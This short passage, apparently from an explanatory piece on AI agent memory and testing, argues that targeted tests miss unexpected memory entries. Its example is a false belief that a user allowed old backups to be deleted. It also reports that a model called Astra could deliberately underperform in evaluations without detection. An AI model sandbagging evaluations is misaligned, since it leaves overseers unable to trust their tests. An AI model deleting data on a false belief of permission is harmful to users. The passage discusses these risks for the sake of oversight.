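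Nobody can write a targeted test for an entry they don't expect, such as a false belief that a user has given permission to delete old backups. A person reading a text memory might come across it by chance. Tests also depend on the agent behaving as it would in real use, but OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to.
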